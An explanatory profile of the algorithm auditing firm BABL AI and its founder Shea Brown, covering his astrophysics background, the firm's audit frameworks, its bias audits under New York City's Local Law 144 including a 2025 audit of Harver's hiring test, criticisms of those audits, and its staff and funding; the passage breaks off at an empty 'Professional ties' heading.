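# BABL AI: how Shea Brown founded and built an algorithm auditing firm

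## From astrophysics to an audit firm, 2018 to 2024

BABL AI is a small company in Iowa City, Iowa, that audits other organisations' AI systems for bias, legal compliance and other risks, and trains people to do the same work. Shea Brown, an astrophysicist then teaching at the University of Iowa, started it as a side business in 2018 and gave notice at the university in early 2024 to run it full time. The company says it has audited and certified AI systems since 2018, advised on responsible practice and taught online courses (Werner, 2025, *BABL AI Founder Dr. Shea Brown Discusses AI Safety, Ethics, and Auditing*). ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI, calls the company a research consultancy in its profile *Shea Brown*, but Brown is one of its fellows, so its view is not fully independent.

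Algorithmic bias occurs when an automated system systematically favours one group of people over another. In a well-known case, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that online searches for names common among Black Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting an arrest record. The advertisements alone do not show the cause. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, points out that Google might have targeted those names deliberately, but that the pattern might also have come from what users searched for and clicked on.

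An algorithm audit is a structured examination of an automated system and how people use it, against stated questions or criteria. Typical questions, as Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* words them, are whether the system functions as designed, whether the design has flaws and whether the system does harm that its creators did not anticipate.

Second-party assessments and third-party audits differ in whom the review is for. A bank that hires an outside adviser to review its lending model, mainly so that the bank can fix any problems, has bought a second-party assessment. In a third-party audit, an independent auditor gives an opinion for people outside the bank, such as regulators or customers, who cannot inspect the model themselves. *The Algorithm Audit* (Pedeferri, 2021) draws a parallel with financial auditing. The bank may well pay for both, but only the third-party auditor's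 opinion has to be credible to people who have no reason to take the bank's word.

### Radio astronomy and machine learning

Brown earned a doctorate in astrophysics at the University of Minnesota. The Org's *Shea Brown*, a business directory entry, also lists earlier degrees in physics and several teaching and research posts at Minnesota and at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, but gives no dates for them. According to Werner, Brown worked as a lumberjack in Maine before all this. Brown said in early 2024 that he had taught at Iowa for almost 12 years, so he started there in about 2012.

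At Iowa he used machine learning on data from radio telescopes. One example is Brown, Bergerud and colleagues (2017), in *Classifying Complex Faraday Spectra with Convolutional Neural Networks*, who set out to sort radio sources in the sky into simple and complex ones. Radio waves from such sources are often polarised, meaning that they oscillate along a particular angle. Magnetised gas on the way to Earth turns that angle, and turns it further at longer wavelengths:

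χ(λ²) = χ₀ + RM · λ²

Here χ₀ is the waves' initial polarization angle, λ is the wavelength, and RM, the rotation measure, depends on the gas and its magnetic field. Plotting the observed angle against the square of the wavelength gives a straight line whose slope is the rotation measure.

The formula holds only for a single source behind a single cloud of gas. Two sources along the same line of sight can blend into a signal that looks simple but yields a rotation measure matching neither source nor their average. Brown had helped describe this ambiguity in a 2011 paper with Damon Farnsworth and Lawrence Rudnick. It became pressing with POSSUM, a survey planned for an Australian telescope array that was to measure more than a million polarised sources. Its first catalogue was to list only the simple ones, so the survey needed an automatic way to identify them.

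The team trained a convolutional neural network, a model that runs small filters along the data and learns which ones best separate the classes. They simulated 130,000 spectra, about half of them with two components, trained the network on 100,000 and used the rest to check its progress. They then tested it on 100,000 new simulated spectra. For each one, the network returned a number between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the source was complex. With the cut-off at 0.5, it missed 7.2% of the complex sources and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the simple ones. Most of the missed sources had a second component that was very faint or very close to the first. When the team excluded those cases and the noisiest signals, the misses fell below 1% and the false alarms below 0.3%. The simulations used simplified noise, and the team left for later work the sources in which emitting and rotating gas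 are mixed.

The journal version (Brown, Bergerud and colleagues, 2019) appeared in *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society* in February 2019. Brown presented the method at a meeting in Lisbon the same year, in *Using Deep Learning to Detect Complex Faraday Rotation Measures*, so he was still doing astronomy after the company had started. Some of the skills carry over directly, because anyone who audits a hiring tool also has to ask which errors it makes in classifying people, where those errors cluster and who chose the cut-off.

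Brown's reasons for turning to those people are less well documented than his astronomy. Krystyn Gutu, who interviewed him for Technically Biased's *Algorithmic Auditing... it's Not Rocket Science, it's Astrophysics* (2024), writes that he did so because he realised AI had produced countless examples of bias. Werner (2024), in *BABL AI CEO Shea Brown Featured on "The Road to Accountable AI"*, writes that Brown's background in astrophysics and machine learning led him to the problems of auditing. The accounts are compatible, but both are short paraphrases written about six years after the event, one by a podcast host and one by the company's writer, and neither names a particular case that prompted him.

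### The 2021 framework

The work also had a more practical prompt. Brown (2021) recalls in *Algorithm Auditing Framework*, a company post from that February, that three years earlier he and two philosophers at Iowa, Jovana Davidovic and Ali Hasan, faced the prospect of doing an "audit" of an algorithm. They found plenty of principles and proposals but nothing they could apply without improvising. So they devised their own framework and, Brown writes, had been "quietly stress-testing" it since. He does not say who wanted the audit, whether it went ahead or what the tests showed.

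Brown, Davidovic and Hasan published the framework as *The algorithm audit* in the journal *Big Data & Society* on 28 January 2021. All three listed BABL AI Research as an affiliation alongside their university departments. They declared that they had no potential conflicts of interest, though an algorithm auditing consultancy had an obvious use for a published method. They also called the framework a sketch that needed further development before anyone could implement it. That fits poorly with the company's later claim to have been auditing and certifying since 2018, and it suggests that the early work was closer to research and advice.

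They argued that some existing proposals were too general to put into practice, while others dealt with technical measures of fairness and ignored the people and institutions around the software. They defined an ethical algorithm audit as an assessment of an algorithm's negative impact on the rights and interests of stakeholders, and of the features or situations that cause that impact. A stakeholder is anyone the algorithm could affect. They deliberately limited the audit to negative impact because regulators and risk managers mostly want to know about harm. Such an audit therefore cannot determine whether a system does more good than harm.

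An auditor begins by defining the audit's purpose and describing the system's context. The purpose might be to check compliance with a legal standard, to help a vendor or buyer control risk, or to inform voters, investors and customers. The context includes who built the system, who uses it and what happens to its output. In an example from Brown and colleagues, biased training data may distort a tool's scores for loan applicants, but more of the harm may come from what a loan officer does with those scores. Audits of the same software can therefore reach different results if their purpose or context differs.

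The framework proper has three parts.

The auditor lists the stakeholders and the interests that the system might plausibly threaten. For software that grades school essays, the stakeholders include students, parents, teachers, the school, the vendor and the regulator. The auditor also has to identify subgroups of students, by race or sex for instance, whom the software might treat differently.

Next, the auditor assesses the system itself on thirteen metrics under five headings: bias, effectiveness, transparency, direct impacts, and security and access. The metrics include accuracy, explainability (how well a person can find out why the system gave a particular output), and the transparency of data use and collection. The auditor scores each one in words, in categories such as good and bad, or on a numerical scale.

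The relevancy matrix connects the two lists. For each pairing of an interest with a metric, the auditor asks how much poor performance on the metric could threaten the interest. In the essay-grading example, Brown and colleagues rate societal bias as highly relevant to a student's interest in non-discrimination and of low relevance to privacy. They rate transparency about data as highly relevant to privacy. They also give it medium relevance to non-discrimination, because the software might learn from students' essays and compound a bias it already has.

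Brown (2021) explains in *The Algorithm Audit*, a post for the journal's blog, that keeping metrics apart from interests makes the auditor think about each stakeholder explicitly. It also lets different people work on the parts separately, and an auditor can reuse a matrix for another system in a similar setting.

An example invented for this report shows how the parts fit together. Suppose an employer uses a tool that reads résumés and rejects low scorers without human review. The auditor considers three interests of applicants and three metrics. Tests show that the tool passes 50 of every 100 men but only 30 of every 100 equally qualified women, largely because it marks down gaps in employment. It therefore scores "poor" on societal bias. It also scores "poor" on explainability, because nobody can say why it rejected a given applicant. The employer tells applicants what data it collects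 and how long it keeps them, so the tool scores "good" on the third metric. The cells below show how relevant each metric is to each interest.

| Applicant's interest | Societal bias (scored poor) | Explainability (scored poor) | Transparency of data use (scored good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | High | Medium | Medium |
| Privacy | Low | Low | High |
| Contesting a rejection | Low | High | Medium |

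The auditor now looks for poor scores in columns where the relevance is high, and finds two. Bias could lead to discrimination, and the lack of explanations could keep an applicant from contesting a rejection. Transparency of data use is highly relevant to privacy, but the tool scores well on it, so the auditor doesn't flag it. The written assessment behind each score should point to remedies. For example, the employer could stop the tool from penalising career gaps, or have a recruiter review rejections and give reasons.

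Another competent auditor could fill in the same table differently. Someone who thinks that unexplained rejections make discrimination nearly impossible to detect would change "Medium" to "High" in the first row, and the tool would then have a third serious problem even though the tool itself had not changed. Brown and colleagues ask for a written justification of every rating, which lets others challenge such choices but does not settle them. They also leave the scales open, and they say that scoring the metrics requires standardised rubrics that still needed much more work. They offer no formula for weighing one stakeholder's interest against another's. They also set no single pass mark, because the consequence of a bad result depends on the purpose of the audit. A risk manager must explain the result in detail, while a member of the public may take it as grounds to reject the system.

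The three acknowledge that some things do not fit the scheme well. Potential for abuse and infringement of legal rights are among the metrics, which are supposed to leave out stakeholders' interests, yet an auditor cannot assess either without considering those interests. They also set aside the question of who should perform audits and under what authority. Pedeferri credits the framework with "clear and effective results", but that judgment is based on the proposal, whose only worked example is fictitious. So much discretion may not be a serious drawback for a consultant advising a client, but an auditor whose opinion must satisfy a regulator needs more definite criteria. BABL AI's later criterion audit works from a published list of requirements.

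### Leaving the university

Brown kept the habit of starting from stakeholders. On the podcast *Irresponsible AI*, his co-host Upol Ehsan, a researcher at Georgia Tech, asks what BABL AI would have done for Rite Aid. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had banned the American pharmacy chain for five years from using facial recognition in its stores. Brown says he would have done an ethical risk assessment, which analyzes who could be harmed, how, and what would reduce the harm. He would have asked who receives the system's alerts, what training those employees have and whether they understand the system's limits, before testing for bias and choosing thresholds. He believes the FTC would have been more lenient if Rite Aid had done this, but calls that a guess and says he has not read the full documentation.

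In the same episode, Brown announces that he gave notice at the university two weeks earlier. He says his "side hustle" has taken up more and more of his time since 2018 and now has a fairly big team, so he can no longer hold two jobs. The current semester will be his last, and he will work full-time at the company from June. He adds, "if I don't go all in now, I'm gonna regret it later". This is the most direct statement of his motives, though it explains why he left teaching in 2024 better than why he took up AI ethics six years earlier.

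The transcript is undated, but the news in it narrows the range. Ehsan and Brown treat the Rite Aid settlement, which the FTC announced in December 2023, as recent. Brown also says that a consortium under the new US AI Safety Institute, which BABL AI was joining, is being finalised "as we speak", and the government launched the consortium in February 2024. The big storm over the Midwest and the last semester under way make January 2024 the most likely month, so the June Brown mentions is June 2024.

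Ehsan then asks whether Brown has tenure, and Brown replies that he has "a permanent job". His title makes it doubtful that he meant tenure. Technically Biased and The Org both give it as Associate Professor of Instruction, a rank that the University of Iowa's physics department lists separately from professor. American universities generally use such titles for teaching posts outside the tenure track, where contracts can be long and renewable but lack tenure's protection against dismissal. Brown gave up a secure job, by his own description, but only that exchange suggests that he gave up tenure.

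## From ethical advice to audits required by law

When Brown resigned from the university, BABL AI was already issuing public audit opinions under a New York City law. The firm's earlier work had mostly been confidential. *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, a 2022 paper by Hasan, Brown and colleagues, draws lessons from four years of advising clients in several industries and assessing their AI systems. Confidentiality agreements kept them from describing any actual assessment, so the paper uses invented examples, and readers have to trust that these resemble the real ones.

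### The early assessments

The team's ethical risk assessments had two stages. The assessors first listed every harm a system might plausibly cause, without yet judging how serious each one was. They read academic work on similar technology and press reports about people's experiences with it, and talked to customers, designers, developers and support staff. They paid most attention to the people a client used the system on, such as job applicants, because those people usually face the most direct risk.

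The assessors then ranked the harms. For each one, they looked for the feature that mainly caused it and asked whether the client could change or drop that feature without defeating the system's purpose. They multiplied each harm's size by its likelihood to estimate the expected harm, and did the same for the nearest alternative without AI. Self-driving cars, for example, might hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, which would make the risk of injury comparatively low. But if the remaining injuries fell more heavily on people of colour because the cameras recognised them less reliably, the assessors would still treat the harm as significant.

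This ranking determined which technical tests for bias to run, whereas the 2021 framework had started from a fixed list of metrics. If the main worry about a résumé-ranking tool is that it overlooks qualified people of colour, the assessors must compare how often it wrongly rejects good candidates in each group. They need realistic résumés labelled with the applicants' own statements of race and gender, which small vendors often lack. Hasan and colleagues admit that their team was too small to have one person choose the test data and another run the tests. Instead, they fixed the dataset in advance and changed it later only after a new, documented discussion.

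All this work was second-party assessment, which Hasan and colleagues considered the main way to examine the social effects of AI systems at the time. A third-party audit needs settled rules to audit against, and few existed. An adviser could also work closely with the client, anticipate future laws and recommend improvements. They concede that outsiders get less assurance of independence, even when the client publishes the results. Their conclusion suited a firm that sold such assessments, but it also fairly described the law in 2022.

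The documents indicate that BABL AI gave advice and carried out assessments from about 2018 and did third-party audits from 2022. The company, however, claims to have audited and certified AI systems since 2018, and Werner (2025) repeats this in *BABL AI Recognized by Ada Lovelace Institute as a Key Voice*. BABL AI's *About Us* also presents it as an auditing firm since that year. Hasan and colleagues called it "a consultancy" in 2022, and they reserved the word "audit" for independent third-party reviews, so the work they describe was not auditing by their definition. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), who all worked for BABL AI, write in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that the company's audits under the New York law began in 2022. The slogan on its home page, "Responsible AI Solutions Since 2018", is vaguer and fits this timeline.

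### Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), which the city council passed in November 2021, gave BABL AI a rule to audit against. Early in 2023 the city still planned to start the audit requirement in April, but it took effect on 5 July 2023 (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*).

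The law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for hiring or promotion and that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that software meets the city's definition of that word only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer who treats the score as one factor among several can conclude that the law does not apply.

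A covered employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates in the city that it uses the tool. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

The audit has to report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

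impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

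Some tools give each candidate a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked for the rival auditor Holistic AI, object in *Local Law 144* that this measure leaves out the rest of the distribution. If half of 100 men and half of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates and 18 of them are men, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.11.

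The city's rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out. BABL AI had to make those decisions itself.

### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues call their solution a criterion audit and model it on financial auditing. An independent auditor decides whether a system meets a list of requirements derived from a particular law or standard. The list must be public and standardised, so that readers can see what the auditor checked. Auditors must have standardised training and accreditation and follow a professional code. At least part of the result must also be public, though the company can protect trade secrets and security.

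The auditor first asks the company, through a questionnaire or interviews, how the system works and whether the company has tested it for bias. The company then submits documents meant to show that it meets each requirement. The auditor reads them, asks for more if they are insufficient, and forms a preliminary opinion.

Next, the auditor checks whether the evidence is true. This may mean inspecting official communication logs or watching an employee repeat a calculation. The auditor reaches a final opinion only after these checks, then writes a report that states whether the company met each criterion and gives the overall result. The company may correct factual errors before publication. Finally, the system receives a certificate recording whether it passed or failed.

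BABL AI normally judges the quality of tests run by the company being audited, or by someone that company hires, rather than testing the tool itself. Lam and colleagues call this indirect verification. They prefer it partly because it is efficient and partly because auditors who run the tests may not be able to judge them impartially.

For Local Law 144 they wrote fourteen criteria: eight on disparate impact (differences in how the tool treats groups), three on governance and three on risk assessment. The law explicitly requires only the disparate impact analysis. They added the other criteria because an impact ratio depends on human choices. For instance, the company has to decide whether a "positive outcome" is an interview or a job offer. Its risk assessment may also show that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results. An impact ratio based on a pass mark would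 then miss the advantage of appearing on that page, and the auditor should ask whether the company used the right measure. Under these criteria, clients carried out the ethical risk assessment that BABL AI used to do for them, and BABL AI checked it.

The requirement for accredited auditors is harder to meet. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that people in the field still learn mostly on the job. BABL AI's lead auditors hold a certificate from ForHumanity, where Brown is a fellow.

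### The Harver audit of July 2025

Harver, a New York company, sells a test that uses short games to measure job applicants' behavioural traits. The software compares each result with a model for the job and returns one of three recommendations, from "Do Not Recommend" to "Highly Recommend". BABL AI's audit of the test, dated 17 July 2025, is attached to *Understanding Your Assessment*, pymetrics' short guide for employers who use the test.

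Harver ran the bias tests in June 2025 on data from 2024. It counted applicants as selected if they scored above the 50th percentile, the default threshold for a recommendation. Women's selection rate was 0.540 and men's 0.545, which gave women an impact ratio of 0.992. The results for the four largest racial and ethnic groups were:

| Group | Applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
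| Black or African American | 16,908 | 0.590 | 1.000 |
| White | 63,086 | 0.571 | 0.967 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 15,030 | 0.542 | 0.918 |
| Asian | 58,958 | 0.539 | 0.914 |

Black applicants had the highest rate, so every other group's rate is divided by theirs. For Asian applicants, the published ratio is 0.539 ÷ 0.590 = 0.914. Harver gave no ratios for three smaller groups because the rules let a company leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of applicants.

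All the ratios are well above 0.8, but the gap of five percentage points between Black and Asian applicants is unlikely to be due to chance. With so many applicants, it is nearly twelve times its standard error. BABL AI's criteria require the company to calculate statistical significance, but the company can pass with a significant difference. It can even pass with a ratio below 0.8 if it justifies the result.

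A larger problem is that Harver did not know the race or ethnicity of 317,513 applicants, about two thirds of the total. Suppose they had the same racial mix as the others, and the selection rate for Black applicants stayed at 59.0%. The Asian impact ratio would then fall below 0.8 if the selection rate for Asian applicants whose race was not recorded was under about 44%, compared with 53.9% for those in the table. That would be a big difference, so the published result may well be roughly right, but nobody can tell without the selection rate for the people left out, which the report does not give.

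On governance, Harver named an internal committee as accountable for the risks of bias. BABL AI accepted Harver's evidence that the committee's duties were defined, that it had carried them out and that it had real influence over changes to the product. For the risk assessment, Harver supplied a document and testimony from the committee's chair. The criteria required the assessment to give each risk a severity, a likelihood, a source, any controls and a justified priority. The public report does not list the risks, so readers do not learn what Harver found.

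BABL AI gave a "pass" on all three parts and overall. In its opinion, Harver had prepared the bias tests and results according to the criteria "in all material respects". It offered "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for a high level of confidence short of a guarantee.

The opinion covers less than the word "pass" suggests. BABL AI states that it did not certify the model as "bias-free", did not look at age, disability or other protected characteristics, and did not check whether employers notify candidates. It also did not decide whether the software falls under Local Law 144. None of the audit's criteria cover whether the games predict how well someone will do a job. Pymetrics nevertheless tells employers in its guide that the audit's findings ensure "that our tools are fair and unbiased", a claim BABL AI had expressly declined to make.

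### Criticisms and replies

The company under audit usually pays the auditor. Lam and colleagues accept this arrangement, which they note is normal in financial auditing, as long as strict safeguards limit conflicts of interest. BABL AI states in the Harver report that its fee does not depend on the result. This removes the most obvious incentive to pass a client, but the law requires a new audit every year, so an auditor still has a reason to keep the client happy. Lam and colleagues write that little stops auditors from making their audits easy to pass, or companies from shopping around for a favourable opinion, and that a strict auditor risks losing business. Financial auditors face the same temptation, but they work under regulators and long-established independence rules that AI auditors lack.

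The auditor also depends on the client's documents and tests. To check these, BABL AI's staff interview employees, inspect samples of the data and watch some of the calculations. But the company admits in *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, a case study for the UK government, that clients can still "lie, hide problems, or modify testing results" without detection. Lam and colleagues concede that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping. Their argument about critical distance is weaker than it looks, because one outside firm could run the tests and another could review them. Cost is a more convincing reason to rely on the client's tests. The case study lists the method's advantages as including savings in time and money and lower liability for the auditor.

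A third objection is that an audit can make a tool look fair when it only complies with the law. Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, studied 116 bias audits published under the law up to early November 2024. BABL AI had produced 16% of them. They criticise the firm for passing a hiring tool made by the company Eightfold in both 2023 and 2024, although demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They also cite its 2024 audit of an image analysis system from HackerRank, a company that tests programmers. That audit used test data instead of real applicants' results, and every group had the same selection rate. They write that such cases raise serious doubts about whether the results have anything to do with the tool's effects in practice.

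They found no published BABL AI audit with a failing result, but this may be weak evidence about its standards. According to the UK case study, the possible results include "Minor Remediations" and "Fail", but BABL AI questions prospective clients first and gives guidance to those who are not ready. In the appendix to the Harver report, BABL AI also says that if the client passes, it drafts the report and certifies the system. Lam and colleagues had described a public report whatever the outcome. If BABL AI follows the appendix, failures never become public, and a reader cannot tell how hard it is to pass.

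Lam and colleagues partly agree with their critics. They criticize the law for not requiring a tool to pass, or an employer to act on bias that an audit reveals. They also warn that a simple pass or fail may confuse readers while the field has not agreed on what those terms mean. Gerchick and colleagues want published guidelines on how auditors reach their verdicts, rather than an end to verdicts.

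### Compliance and enforcement

Few employers have published audits. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), only nineteen audits appeared in the law's first six months. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The law requires a new audit every year, but for 25 audit reports from 2023, they could find only 13 follow-up reports from 2024.

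These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier researchers who called the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

The city did little to find out. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's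 recommendations, including better handling of complaints. If it follows through, more employers may decide they need an audit, and auditors may have to defend audits they have already sold.

### What BABL AI sells now

By June 2026 BABL AI offered much more than New York audits. Its services page, *AI Audits*, also lists preparation for the EU AI Act, certification to ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for how organisations manage AI), audits under the EU's Digital Services Act and several US services. Parts of the page look unfinished. For the Digital Services Act audit, the company promises help with selection rates and impact ratios, which belong to the New York law. The page also describes the EU AI Act's rules as not final, although the EU adopted the act in 2024. The page gives no sales figures, so it is evidence only of what the company offers.

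The laws and standards behind these services create different kinds of demand. The EU AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk and requires a check before a provider puts it on the market, but BABL AI explains that the provider does this check. BABL AI sells help with preparation, including recommendations and corrective actions. Under the 2022 definitions, that is a second-party assessment, so the company has returned to giving advice in this part of its work.

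The Digital Services Act does require audits, but only of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. There are few such companies, and BABL AI, a small firm in Iowa, has to compete with much larger auditors for their business.

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, so demand depends on whether customers and business partners ask for the certificate. BSI, a British standards body that sells this certification, says the market is growing and the Big Four accountancy firms are entering it. In July 2025 BSI published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the bodies that issue these certificates. BABL AI offers to certify organisations and to help them apply ISO/IEC 42001. It does not say that it would do both for the same client, but Lam and colleagues list rules against selling other services to audit clients among the possible safeguards of independence.

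California may eventually matter more to BABL AI because the firm specialises in hiring tools. In October 2026, *California creates independent AI auditors* (Belsky, 2026) reported on two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, intended to create independent oversight of AI in workplaces. The bills would bring BABL AI new work if they led employers to commission audits, but rules that only governed auditors could add to its costs without bringing it clients.

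## Staff, collaborators and growth

In August 2026 BABL AI listed 23 people on its website, four of them with the title AI Auditor. The list did not separate full-time from part-time staff, but the number of full-time staff is probably well below 23. Ten of the people listed have "advisor" or "consultant" in their titles, and at least eight have held a university post, had another job or studied for a degree elsewhere while working with the firm.

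### The leadership

Brown is founder and chief executive. Three colleagues now have the title of co-founder: Jovana Davidovic, chief ethics officer; Jeffery Recker, chief operating officer; and Khoa Lam, chief product officer. *The BABL Way*, the firm's December 2023 statement of its values, lists Brown as the only founder and gives the other three only their job titles.

Davidovic has the best documented claim. She and Hasan had worked with Brown since about 2018, although no source gives the date either philosopher formally joined. Hasan is now a senior advisor. He also heads Iowa's philosophy department, according to the University of Iowa's *Ali Hasan, PhD*, and this may explain his lighter role.

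Lam seems to have joined later. Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *2022–2023 CFP* lists Lam as a BABL AI researcher on a project that won funding in December 2022. The Org's *Khoa Lam*, a business directory entry, gives a start date of February 2022, which is consistent with that listing but not confirmed by the firm. Recker was chief operating officer by December 2023, but no source gives his start date. The title of co-founder therefore seems to reflect how important a person is to the firm today more than whether they were there when it started.

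### Who does what

Davidovic leads an advisory practice that helps organisations in healthcare, insurance, finance and government build and evaluate AI systems, according to *BABL AI Ethics Chief Awarded $1M Grant* (Werner, 2026). Philosophy is also useful in the audits themselves, because an auditor has to decide whether a company's ethical reasons for an important choice are acceptable. Lam and colleagues want people with expertise in ethics or sociology to make such judgments and people with technical skills to judge the statistical tests, so several auditors may share one audit. An auditor who reads the company's risk assessment and finds a risk that the impact ratios could miss should tell the colleague checking the ratios.

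The four AI Auditors have varied backgrounds. Werner (2023) writes in *BABL AI Expands Expert Team with Addition of Accomplished AI Auditors* that Dinah Rabe had advised public bodies on data and governance, and that Luna Olavarría Gallegos specialised in bias and data quality in language models. Werner (2025) says Ayşegül Güzel's background is in data science and AI ethics. Max Rizzuto was a fourth-year student of data science and philosophy at Northeastern University when the firm hired them.

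None of the announcements mentions experience in financial auditing. Yet Lam and colleagues call training in standard audit methods a fundamental requirement, and they look to financial auditing for those methods. An auditor needs to know how to weigh evidence, spot the risk of a material misstatement (an error big enough to mislead the reader of a report) and control the quality of their own work. Company announcements are short and selective, so the four may well have learned these skills in training or on the job without the announcements mentioning it.

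Son-U Michael Paik is BABL AI's general counsel. Goldah Nekesa Matete, a lawyer who had worked at the United Nations and the International Criminal Court, joined as a consultant in January 2025 (Werner, 2025, *BABL AI Welcomes Goldah Nekesa Matete as a Consultant*). Mitt Regan, a law professor at Georgetown University, is a senior advisor. Bryan Ilg runs sales, and Paul Garcia, another consultant, looks for government business.

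### Additions since 2023

The company announced at least twelve additions between November 2023 and June 2025:

| Announced | People | Role on joining | On the team page in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2023 | Dinah Rabe, Luna Olavarría Gallegos | AI auditors | Both |
| 20 November 2023 | Abhi Sanka, Abhinav Mittal, Siobhan Durcan | Consultants | Mittal only |
| End of 2023 | Karim Ginena, Piero Soave | Governance advisor, policy advisor | Soave only |
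| 13 January 2025 | Goldah Nekesa Matete | Consultant | Yes |
| 12 February 2025 | Ayşegül Güzel | AI auditor | Yes |
| 21 February 2025 | Max Rizzuto | AI auditor | Yes |
| 27 February 2025 | "Fred" (no surname given) | Sales leader | No |
| 4 June 2025 | Emily Brown | Senior marketing advisor | Yes |

At least seven of the twelve had taken BABL AI's own course for auditors. They include all three consultants in *BABL AI Strengthens Its Expert Team with Notable Additions* (Werner, 2023) and both advisors in the firm's year-end announcement (BABL AI, 2023). One of those advisors, Soave, was working for Amazon at the time. Güzel also took the course, according to *BABL AI Welcomes Ayşegül Güzel as a New AI Auditor* (Werner, 2025). The course lets the firm watch people work before it recruits them. But much of the team learned auditing from the people whose methods it now applies, so newcomers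 may be less likely to question those methods.

The announcements record who joined but not how large the firm was, so they don't show how fast it grew. In January 2026 the company added notes to its 2023 announcements claiming that it had since strengthened its "auditor network", but it gave no numbers. The number of people with the title AI Auditor is more informative. BABL AI announced two in November 2023 and two more in February 2025, and it listed the same four in August 2026. It may still have done more audits over that time, because Lam, Brown or outside contractors can also work on them.

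### Davidovic outside the firm

*Iowa Magazine*, a University of Iowa publication, profiled Davidovic on 16 January 2026 (University of Iowa, *Articles from January 2026*, 2026). According to Werner's *BABL AI Ethics Chief Featured in Iowa Magazine for Global Work* (2026), the profile describes her work on AI in war, in which she helps governments and militaries deal with autonomous weapons and with software that helps them choose targets. "When these things fail, they can fail on a grand scale," she told the magazine.

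Her main project is a three-year study of how to manage the ethical risks of such systems. The Research Council of Norway is paying 11.5 million kroner (about $1.03 million) for it, as Zaluska (2025) reported for the university. Davidovic and her team will interview weapons developers to learn who makes which decisions, from development and testing to purchase and use in the field. They then want to turn the findings into tools for reducing harm to civilians. Their partners include the Norwegian defence and foreign ministries, the Norwegian Red Cross and Georgetown University. The approach resembles BABL AI's ethical risk assessments.

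BABL AI announced the grant in January 2026, eleven months after the university reported it. The money supports research at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), where Davidovic is a senior researcher, and is not income for the company. PRIO describes the University of Iowa as her primary employer and also lists a fellowship at the United States Naval Academy. She has also consulted for a second ethics firm, Principia. Principia's *Jovana Davidovic* mentions clients such as multinational banks and large professional service firms, and risk assessments for technology companies and the military. BABL AI would need to check for conflicts of interest if it audited any of those clients.

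### Prize money and research grants

BABL AI's best documented income is the $25,000 it received for winning first place in a competition for new businesses at the University of Iowa's John Pappajohn Entrepreneurial Center (Iowa JPEC) on 18 April 2024. It competed in the division for faculty, staff, graduate students and start-ups from the business incubator, where six winners shared $60,000. Iowa JPEC's table of winners shows that no other entrant in any division received as much.

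The prize came from Brown's employer, about six weeks before he planned to start working full-time at the company. The Gazette's *AI audit idea wins top prize at UI innovation challenge* (2024) still describes him as an associate professor teaching physics and astrophysics. Neither the centre nor the newspaper explains how the judges chose the winner, so the award is better evidence of local support than of the quality of the firm's audits.

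Research grants may have brought in more. In December 2022 the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab announced over $930,000 for nearly 20 projects on auditing AI. The lab does not give BABL AI's share, but an equal split would have been about $50,000 per project. Brown, Lam and Benjamin Lange, now a senior advisor, proposed to develop a standard method for bias audits, derive criteria for Local Law 144 from it, test them in real audits and study the results. Their proposal is close to the criterion audit they published with colleagues in 2024, so the grant evidently helped pay for a method the firm now uses with clients.

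The lab had also "partly funded" an earlier study of how organisations govern their use of AI, according to Brown (2023) in *The Current State of AI Governance*. The team spent a year on surveys, interviews and a literature review, and found that significantly less than half of organisations using or developing AI had any formal or substantial governance for it. Since the study came out in March 2023, it must have started before the December 2022 awards, so its funding was probably separate.

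There are no reliable public figures for BABL AI's revenue, profit or any outside investment. Corridor Business Journal's *BABL AI takes top prize at Iowa JPEC Innovation Challenge Awards* (2024) calls Brown the firm's owner but does not say whether his co-founders hold shares.

### Professional ties

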